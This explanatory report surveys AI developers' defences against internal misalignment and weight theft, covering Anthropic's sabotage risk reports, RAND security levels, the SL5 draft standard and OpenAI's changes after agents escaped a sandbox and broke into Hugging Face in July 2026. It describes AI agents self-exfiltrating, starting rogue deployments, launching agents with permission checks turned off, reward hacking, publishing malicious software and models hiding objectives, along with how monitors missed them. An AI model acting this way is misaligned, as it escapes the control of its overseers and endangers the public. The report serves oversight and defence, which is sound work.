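Anthropic has published the most detailed case that agents inside a developer are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers eight pathways, four of which involve undermining safety research or planting something that helps a future misaligned model. The other four are self-exfiltration, a persistent rogue deployment inside Anthropic, sabotage of research at another AI developer, and interference with a major government's decisions.

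Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. The February 2026 report used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low" in a report that focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument alone would have supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

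These ratings concern only catastrophic harm. In February, Anthropic said it prioritised sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by half (from 10 per cent to 15, say). Agents could therefore break into a research cluster, as they did at OpenAI, or cause the company to lose a valuable secret without contradicting a rating of "low".

### Why does Anthropic think its models lack dangerous goals?

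Part of the case is that the models probably don't have the goal of doing serious harm. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 makes this argument in the most detail. It distinguishes a model that pursues a dangerous goal consistently, in many kinds of situations, from one that does so in only a few. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4.6 was not the first kind and somewhat less confident that it was not the second, because detecting the second kind depends on testing the right situations.

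One reason was that people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, very widely without finding signs of such goals, and Opus 4.6 was similar to it. Anthropic acknowledged that this argument works only if the earlier model is not dramatically less capable and has given no significant warning signs.

Those conditions soon became harder to meet. Mythos Preview followed within two months and was a much bigger step up from Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's new models usually are. The comparison works better for Model 2, which is only a modest advance on Mythos 5. Mythos 5, however, published malicious software during a test. Anthropic attributes this to persistence rather than a hidden goal, but the record is still less clean than it was in February.

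Anthropic also checked whether its training encouraged Opus 4.6 to seek power or try to change the wider world. It gave Opus 4.5 the code for each environment in which Opus 4.6 had learned by trial and error, and asked it to score how much each one encouraged such behavior, from 0 to 100. Opus 4.5 failed to grade a small minority of the environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. This is somewhat reassuring, though it relies on one Claude model to judge how Anthropic trained the next.

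Anthropic thought dangerous goals were more likely to arise from reward hacking than from direct encouragement to seek power. OpenAI's later experience supports this, since the company suspects that reward hacking during training contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

The report's remaining evidence comes from attempts to make misaligned models on purpose, which usually produced inconsistent ones. One model misbehaved in some settings and not in others, and models trained to lie about certain subjects tended to admit it when pressed. In another project, researchers needed a lot of extra training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden objective. So a small mistake in training probably wouldn't produce a skilled and consistent deceiver. But most of these experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic became less confident in this kind of evidence after the Hugging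 Face attack.

### Would the company notice in time?

Anthropic's August report also argues that the company would probably stop a misaligned model before it caused a catastrophe. For harm that staff can undo, the argument is that the model would have to make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors its agents, and that staff would detect at least one and then fix the problem.

Monitoring protects a company better against slow sabotage that takes many steps than against an act that needs to succeed only once. Suppose that monitoring covers 80 per cent of an agent's work and catches 80 per cent of the harmful attempts it covers. Each attempt then has a 64 per cent chance of being caught and a 36 per cent chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of three is 1 − 0.36³, or about 95 per cent.

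The attempts may also not be independent. thezvi doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different enough from the everyday misbehaviour companies already see and tolerate. If staff dismiss one sign of it, they may dismiss the next for the same reason.

Several of these steps failed in 2026. The August report discloses that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic also found the break-ins from its own hacking tests only when it searched old records after OpenAI's announcement. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. OpenAI's detection worked, but its response failed.

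These cases make it hard to treat any of the steps as nearly certain to work. But we can't tell from them how often each step fails, and Anthropic may monitor everyday internal work better than it monitored tests.

METR's reviews provide a limited outside check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions during the publication process.

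### Self-exfiltration

Staff can remove bad code or repeat a spoiled experiment, but they can't recover model weights once an agent has copied them outside the company. Anthropic therefore treats self-exfiltration as an irreversible threat and assesses it separately from the argument about repeated attempts. Its August report says that catastrophic harm from irreversible threats inside the company is "likely to be mitigated", provided that the misalignment is a kind Anthropic already knows about or appears only in some situations. Anthropic expects to detect such an attempt, and to be able to limit the damage if one succeeds.

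It is less confident about a model with a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of what the model does. It calls mitigation in that case only "somewhat likely" and relies mainly on its judgement that such a model is very unlikely to exist. But thezvi finds even "somewhat likely" too optimistic, because a company that hasn't noticed the misalignment has probably not protected itself against it.

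thezvi is also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from exfiltrating themselves, and sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm. The second objection looks stronger than the first, because upload limits slow any large theft, whereas Anthropic's belief that an escaped copy would struggle to survive dates from Mythos Preview in April and depends on abilities that have been improving quickly.

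METR's main reservation is about the kind of evidence available. METR (2026) said in its March review of the report on Opus 4.6 that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Model 2 has no such record because Anthropic does not intend to release it. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but it also removes one way for outsiders to discover that something is wrong.

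Public use is a weak test of whether a model would self-exfiltrate. A customer's agent has no access to its own weights, so months without incident are better evidence of the model's general behaviour than of what it would do with that access.

### A persistent rogue deployment

Anthropic classes a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, like self-exfiltration, as an irreversible threat. It again estimates that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, because staff would probably discover the deployment and could then shut it down.

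This estimate seems to conflict with METR's finding that agents could plausibly have started rogue deployments as early as February or March because the two organisations asked different questions. METR asked whether agents could start even a small deployment, while Anthropic asks whether one could last long enough, and do enough, to contribute to a catastrophe. A deployment large enough to do that is easier to find, as thezvi points out, so Anthropic's more demanding definition makes it easier to reach a reassuring conclusion.

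The important disagreement is about whether small deployments grow into large ones. Ajeya Cotra fears that a modest deployment could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it. If small deployments tend to grow, METR's finding is a reason to worry about large ones too. If they usually collapse when a job ends or a budget runs out, as most of the July attack did, Anthropic's estimate is more reasonable. There is very little evidence either way, since nobody has publicly reported a deployment that was trying to last.

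A rogue deployment could also exist without any escape or break-in. Mythos 5.1 very occasionally launched additional agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's monitoring caught these cases, and they were nothing like a persistent deployment. But they suggest that an agent could take a first step towards one just by trying to finish a task quickly, without planning to evade anyone.

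### Sabotage at another developer

AI companies also use each other's models. In February, Anthropic expected major technology companies, in some cases including other frontier AI developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially. A misaligned Claude agent could then have insider-like access at a company that did not train it. It might sabotage that company's research or weaken the code it was helping write.

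Anthropic admits that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about its own use. The customer can see what the agent does to its systems but can't examine the model's training or weights. Neither company has everything it would need to investigate a suspicious case, and if they are competitors, they may be reluctant to share what they have.

The February report treats this as a separate pathway. Anthropic gave it no section in its April assessment of Mythos Preview, probably because few outsiders could use that model, but included it again in August. Anthropic now argues that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use its models than when Anthropic does, because any one customer uses them less and more cautiously. Anthropic considers such harm from outside use only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it began, a weaker claim than it makes about known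 kinds of misalignment inside the company.

The argument about cautious use is plausible for a bank or a hospital but less convincing for another frontier developer, which has the same commercial reasons as Anthropic to automate its research and may give agents just as much freedom. Anthropic's better argument is that a model would need a motive to harm one particular customer's research, and the company has found no sign of one.

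METR's March review also covered this pathway, and weeks of public use are more relevant here because the users include other developers. But damage to research can take a long time to discover. An experiment that fails because an agent sabotaged it may look much like one that was a bad idea, so a customer might never report it as an incident.

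## What security measures do experts recommend?

Much of the published advice for AI developers builds on a 2024 RAND study that set out scales for rating attackers and defences. The study covers only the theft of model weights. Later work also covers sabotage and the theft of research secrets, and has begun to address agents that attack the company they work for.

### How RAND developed its advice

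RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six government specialists in information security. With their help, RAND listed ways someone might steal AI model weights. It included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that had not become public.

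The list has 38 of these attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, defeating the access control system, and getting around it, for example through a less secure copy of the weights. The other five cover attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Physical intrusion includes seven vectors, ranging up to a military takeover.

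For each attack vector, the experts estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the vector it guards against. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably beyond criminals but within reach of states, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

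The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed widely about physical intrusion, suppliers, the recruitment of staff and the abilities of states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so the list probably understates what states can do.

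### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, strong authentication and encrypted storage. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 upwards, the measures increasingly change how researchers work.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company keeps the weights | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure uses | Physically separate systems with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights |
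| How staff use them | Mostly through software that makes copying difficult | Through special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary programs | Never alone, and almost always in person |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more, at least ten with direct experience of state-level attacks | No higher number given |
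| Insiders | Background checks for everyone, and screening every six months for people with sensitive access | Programmes modelled on those for US classified information and nuclear weapons staff | Protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |
| Testing | An elite outside team with employee credentials and access to the code | A team with experience of foreign intelligence services | An active search for unknown flaws |

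Independent layers are defences that should each hold even if all the others fail. If testers get through any one layer, RAND counts that as a failure of the whole system.

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures in the levels below it, so a company with more than 2,000 employees already needs a security team of more than 100 people at SL3.

RAND suggests that at SL3, no more than 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights through an interface that limits output. No more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

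These benchmarks are based on expert judgement, not on trials of companies that meet them. RAND offers them as a way to calibrate a company's plans and says they are not a compliance standard.

### Which measures are ready to use?

The main recommendations vary widely in maturity. In the table below, "established" measures are those that organisations already use widely, whether or not anyone has shown that they can stop an attack by a capable state.

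| Measure | Failure it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | A thief finds a forgotten or poorly protected copy | Established |
| Least privilege and joint approval | One stolen account or disloyal employee can reach everything | Established |
| Separated networks | An intruder moves from office systems to the weights | Established in government, but unproven for training across several sites |
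| Encryption while the weights are in use | An intruder who controls a server reads the weights as the model runs | Partly available |
| Hardware that never releases the weights | Someone with authorised access copies them | Research |
| Insider programmes | Staff steal the weights, or an outsider bribes or threatens them into helping | Established, but private companies can only vet people so far |
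| Testing by skilled outsiders | Staff overlook their own mistakes | Established, but without agreed specifications for the most demanding tests |
| Screening of incoming data | Text or code from outside corrupts a model | Research |
| Formal verification | A design flaw lets a system do something it should never do | Usable for some components, research for whole AI systems |

The cheapest of these measures are probably limiting the number of copies of a model and giving each user only the access their work requires, known as least privilege. RAND treats control of the copies as a prerequisite for many other defences, since a company can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about. Neither measure needs new technology, but researchers can no longer put a model wherever is most convenient for their work.

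Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, but not while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing protects them during this step by decrypting data only inside a part of the processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read. Even an intruder who has taken over the server can't see the weights.

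RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although in 2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips. It had improved by 2026, but gaps remained. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that commercial products come with no guarantee against physical attacks on the hardware.

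RAND's most ambitious proposal is to keep a model's weights in a version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities protect their most important keys in a similar way. Users could query the model and do limited further training, but nobody, whatever their permissions, could make the module output the weights.

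RAND considers a tamper-proof weight module far more robust than its other approaches, but in 2024 it knew of no working example. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such a module eighth in importance and said the field still had to design and build it. Even a perfect module would not stop someone from misusing the model through permitted requests, so it would do little against distillation or against a rogue deployment that uses the model where it already runs.

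Insider-threat programmes combine background checks, monitoring and an easy way to report concerns. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports having a reporting channel, but the figure doesn't show how many harmless employees behave similarly, and in most of the cases nobody had noticed anything.

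Outside testing is useful only if the testers can mount serious attacks. RAND recommends giving them large budgets, the system's design and whatever access they ask for. At SL4, it also recommends regular attempts to get data out of the protected systems. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' exercise ranked specifications for top-tier testing second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing.

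### A detailed standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is turning RAND's highest security level into a detailed standard. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves most other measures to later versions. It also covers more than RAND did, since it aims to protect research and software from theft and models from sabotage.

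The draft would put the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" contain the systems that need direct access to the model weights. Those systems run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't run code there as they write it. Experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges.

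Each enclave has to fit inside one building. If a transfer between enclaves exceeds a set limit, staff must carry the data on encrypted storage devices. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for help finding a way around this. They are unsure whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

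The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence. They have no windows except where safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that prevent anyone from following an authorised person inside. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected areas at all times.

The draft sets out five levels of staff vetting modelled on government security clearances. Employees fill in a long disclosure form based on the official one, and the company checks them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND suggests more frequent screening, every six months, at SL3, although the draft adds intensive monitoring for people in the most sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be good enough, because a company can use only information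 it can legally collect.

The draft also requires companies to hold all incoming data in a separate area until they have screened it for material that could corrupt a model. But it says that today's screening methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a company could follow the draft exactly and still not be secure at SL5 in this respect.

### What changes when the attacker is an agent?

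Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat and say that defences against state attackers would also work against much of this threat. Their first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

The claim of overlap is convincing for isolated networks, signed code and joint approval of sensitive actions, which restrict any attacker who works through a computer. It is less convincing for guards, windowless rooms and background checks, which would matter mainly if an agent had human help.

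Some of the advice needs to change because agents are fast. At SL3, RAND allows two days to install critical security updates on employees' devices and seven days on production systems. In seven days, an agent could make 84 attempts to turn a flaw into an attack, even if it made one at a time and took the full two hours that ExploitGym allows for each (7 × 24 ÷ 2 = 84). Companies facing agents will probably have to install the most urgent updates within hours, or disconnect the affected systems until they can.

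Requiring two employees to approve a change provides a check because they can judge it independently. Two copies of one model may share the same fault, so the second copy's approval should not count as a second approval. RAND's SL4 rule that changes to the most sensitive code must wait at least 24 hours is still useful, provided people read the changes during that time.

It makes more sense to limit what each agent can do on each task than to limit how many have access. Access limits designed for people are of little use for agents, since a company may start thousands of them in a day. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. These frameworks would let a company set detailed rules on what an agent may do in outside systems and later check what it did.

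The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, but this would not deter a misaligned agent that acts for itself. They ranked ways to share information about threats and incidents second. Sharing would help against both kinds of attacker, because developers use similar models and test environments and tend to have similar accidents.

The isolated network in the SL5 draft would have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching the internet through the package service in the July attack on Hugging Face. By itself, it would not have stopped them from moving through OpenAI's own research systems. A company that runs agents also has to separate them from each other and from internal services, as carefully as it separates its network from the internet.

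Agents also weaken the assumption that only states have a ready supply of unknown flaws. RAND recommends four independent security layers at SL4 instead of two because attackers at that level may have many such flaws. The agents in July found several within days. A developer that expects attacks by agents may therefore need more than two layers, even if it sees no reason for a state to attack it.

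Formal verification would be especially valuable against a capable agent. It means proving mathematically that a system can't do a particular thing, such as send weights outside a boundary. A correct proof holds however clever the attacker is, as long as the real system matches the description in the proof. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked this work ninth in importance. RAND already asks for it at SL5, but only for critical hardware components, which are much simpler than a developer's whole computing system.

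The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents describes four layers of measures that society could use to defend itself against them.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep capable agents away from attackers for longer | Protecting weights, giving defenders better access to strong models |
| Defend | Leave agents less to attack | Safer AI-written code, automated discovery and repair of flaws |
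| Detect | Notice agents and identify them | Decoys designed for agents, shared intelligence about their behaviour |
| Disrupt | Stop an attack that is under way | Cutting off computing power and money, interfering with the agent's model |

An AI developer has a part in all four layers. It is a target that needs defending, and securing its model weights also delays the spread of dangerous agents to everyone else. It is best placed to disrupt an agent running on its own machines because it can switch them off. If the agent escapes, the developer needs help from cloud companies, banks and governments.

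The report argues that no single measure is likely to stop a sophisticated agent. It describes its suggestions as starting points and says that most of them are unvalidated. For example, RAND recommends decoys from SL3 upwards but acknowledges that many experts think they don't work even against people.

### What would strong security cost?

The drawback that RAND's experts debated most was the effect on research. SL3 already rules out much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work, because that software gives users full access to the weights. At SL4, the most widely used machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own.

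Restricting access to the weights would also hinder safety research, since interpretability researchers often need to work with them directly. RAND proposes letting these researchers work freely on an isolated network, which keeps the research possible but makes it slower and harder to expand. A developer worried about misaligned agents should count this as a loss of safety as well as productivity.

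At SL4, RAND also recommends that the security team be able to veto product decisions. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, if a serious fault occurs on the isolated network, staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it.

The financial cost is large but hard to estimate. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a US government programme to reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that building full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is comparable to what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Not all of this would be an extra cost, because the data centres would also do useful work.

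Developers can't get many of these measures quickly, even if they have the money. Chip makers have to design in security features before production begins, so a developer that asks for them later must wait for another generation of chips. Secure buildings also take years. The SL5 Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The draft standard is mainly for laboratories close to automating their research, so the defences could easily arrive after laboratories have passed that point.

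Several measures would also make developers depend on governments. Only intelligence agencies can warn a company about many state operations, check an applicant against classified records, or test its defences with the methods that the most capable states use. Nevo wants American agencies to run quarterly exercises in which they attack important AI systems, with methods that include physical intrusion and previously unknown software flaws.

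Agencies that help by testing a developer's defences also learn exactly where they are weak. RAND mostly assumes that any state trying to steal the weights is foreign, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations.

### Can a private company reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. The experts disagreed about whether SL5 is a meaningful goal. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures were enough to stop every kind of attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

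AI developers are still far from SL5. Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force expects that, without a change of course, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Nevo argues that market forces will not lead companies to protect their models well enough. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or secretly alters its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. It also falls behind if it slows down for security and its competitors don't. Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centres and that companies help run them, much as contractors run America's national laboratories.

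*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This would address the incentive problem but deepen the dependence on government. It would help developers in other countries only if their governments did the same.

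Nevo and the Task Force reply similarly to the objection that SL5 would cripple research. They want to create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to adopt it yet. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies could then continue at their present speed until their models became dangerous or valuable enough to justify the switch.

This is a sensible way to deal with long lead times, but it has two weaknesses. Much of the expense comes before the switch, because the buildings and chips have to be in place first. The company also has to decide early enough, since moving a model into a secure building won't help if a thief copies it during the six months of preparation. Nevo suggests that small pilot facilities could house a model at short notice if its developer discovers after training that it needs stronger protection, which would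 shorten the delay.

These proposals come from a fairly small group of people. Nevo is also a senior author of Gekker and colleagues' agenda, and people from Irregular contributed to the RAND study, the agenda and the SL5 draft. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusions independently.

A developer can benefit from improving its security even without reaching SL5, because many of the agents and criminals it may face are much weaker than the most capable states. RAND recommends completing one security level before investing heavily in the next, but starting early on anything that takes years to build.

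The hardest problem with SL5 may be serving customers. The draft standard covers research, training and internal use on a network that the public can't reach. RAND thinks a company could offer a model to the public at SL5 only with something like the secure weight module, which does not yet exist. Thiergart and colleagues reply that once AI can automate research, developers will earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access. Until then, a company that moved its best model to SL5 would give up the income from selling access to it.

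## What have developers and governments committed to?

No frontier developer appears to have promised to reach SL5 by a particular date. Most have instead published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. These frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies write the frameworks themselves and can revise them, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some of their contents.

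### What the company frameworks promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until February 2026, the policy worked largely by fixed rules. When a model reached certain levels of ability, Anthropic had to meet stricter protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the company removed all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope on 14 May 2025. Before that, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first put the standard into effect eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4.

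Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies less on fixed rules. It consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and Risk Reports that assess how dangerous its models are. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises only to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

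A roadmap goal is easier to drop than a rule that blocks a release, but the old rules were not very firm either, since Anthropic could narrow one of them a week before it applied. In April 2026, the company gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of its investors. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model rated Critical must have them during development. When OpenAI adopted this version in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for hacking in September 2026, so it had to work out many of the requirements while the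 model was already in training.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties RAND's security levels (SLs) to what a model can do. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. An earlier version said that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

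xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets a single standard for security. The company says its protections are sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

The large Chinese developers do not appear to have published anything as detailed. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, so the promise covers those weights only until their release.

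| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Which attackers it should stop | Insiders and the company's own agents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set levels of ability until February 2026; now mainly roadmap goals and risk assessments | Criminals and most other non-state groups, but not states that use new methods | Excludes sophisticated insiders; Risk Reports cover its own agents | Outside reviewers, whom the Trust must approve |
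| OpenAI | A High rating before release, or a Critical rating during development | No class of attacker named | Screens staff and sandboxes models | An internal advisory group, a board committee and outside auditors |
| Google DeepMind | Set levels of ability | Those that RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | Insiders from SL3 upwards; separate safety reviews for misaligned models | Mainly internal councils |
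| xAI | No trigger; one standard | Motivated non-state actors | Does not treat insiders separately; tests models for deception | Mainly its own staff |
| Z.ai | No trigger; covers all unreleased weights | No class of attacker named | Covers insiders but does not mention agents | No outside checker named |

The documents date from 2024 to 2026, and a company may have tightened its security without updating its framework. The commitments also differ in how easy it would be to show that a company had broken them. xAI's promise is short, but a single theft by a criminal group would break it. OpenAI mostly promises to apply particular controls, and a model could be stolen even if OpenAI applied all of them.

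OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encrypted weights, approval by more than one person, staff screening and outside audits as security measures. Under the heading of insider threats, it also says that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes with outbound connections restricted by default. Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from such a sandbox and got into Hugging Face's systems.

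### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI first quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven most of the attack. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down" in an interview that thezvi quotes.

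The company is now limiting its research clusters' network access to a short list of approved destinations and closing indirect routes to the internet, such as the package service that the agents used in July. The riskiest work can use only a cached internet service. The controls should also prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

OpenAI has also strengthened isolation. Untrusted code that a model writes must run inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the underlying computer. Two independent sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI designed the new system on the assumption that agents may take over any one machine or service, including through previously unknown flaws. This is a sensible response to what happened in July, when a flaw in one service gave access to everything else.

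The biggest running cost is monitoring. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not monitored the tests that led to the attack because it underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

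OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took much longer to spread, but it would be too slow to stop the theft of a research secret.

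OpenAI is also centralising its incident response, because its staff saw several warnings before July's attack but did not connect them. The new process specifies which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

An incident on 20 September tested some of these changes. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for its most serious alerts, but it is unclear whether this was one of them. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October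 and blocked the route the agent had used in two separate layers.

OpenAI has since built a central control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher who wrote the experiment did not include a way to stop it. The system would have made little difference in September, when nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The isolation described above applies mainly to research. Models have the most insider-like access once employees start using them in their ordinary work, when they can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies more at this stage on the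 model's training, classifiers and monitoring.

In October 2026, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says it has since patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

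In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. It also promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests. That promise seems worthwhile because many of the summer's incidents began with a contractor's test environment.

### Which duties are legally binding?

| Place | Binding | Voluntary |
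|---|---|---|
| European Union | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and their infrastructure | The Code of Practice, which gives the details |
| United States | In California, large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Pledges that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 |
| Britain | General network security rules for certain services | A government code on the cybersecurity of AI |
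| China | General duties to protect networks and data and to report serious incidents | A national AI safety framework and industry pledges |

Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that every leading model exceeds. The duty has applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

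The Act does not define "adequate", so companies look to the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, while others have to find their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. They are exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model.

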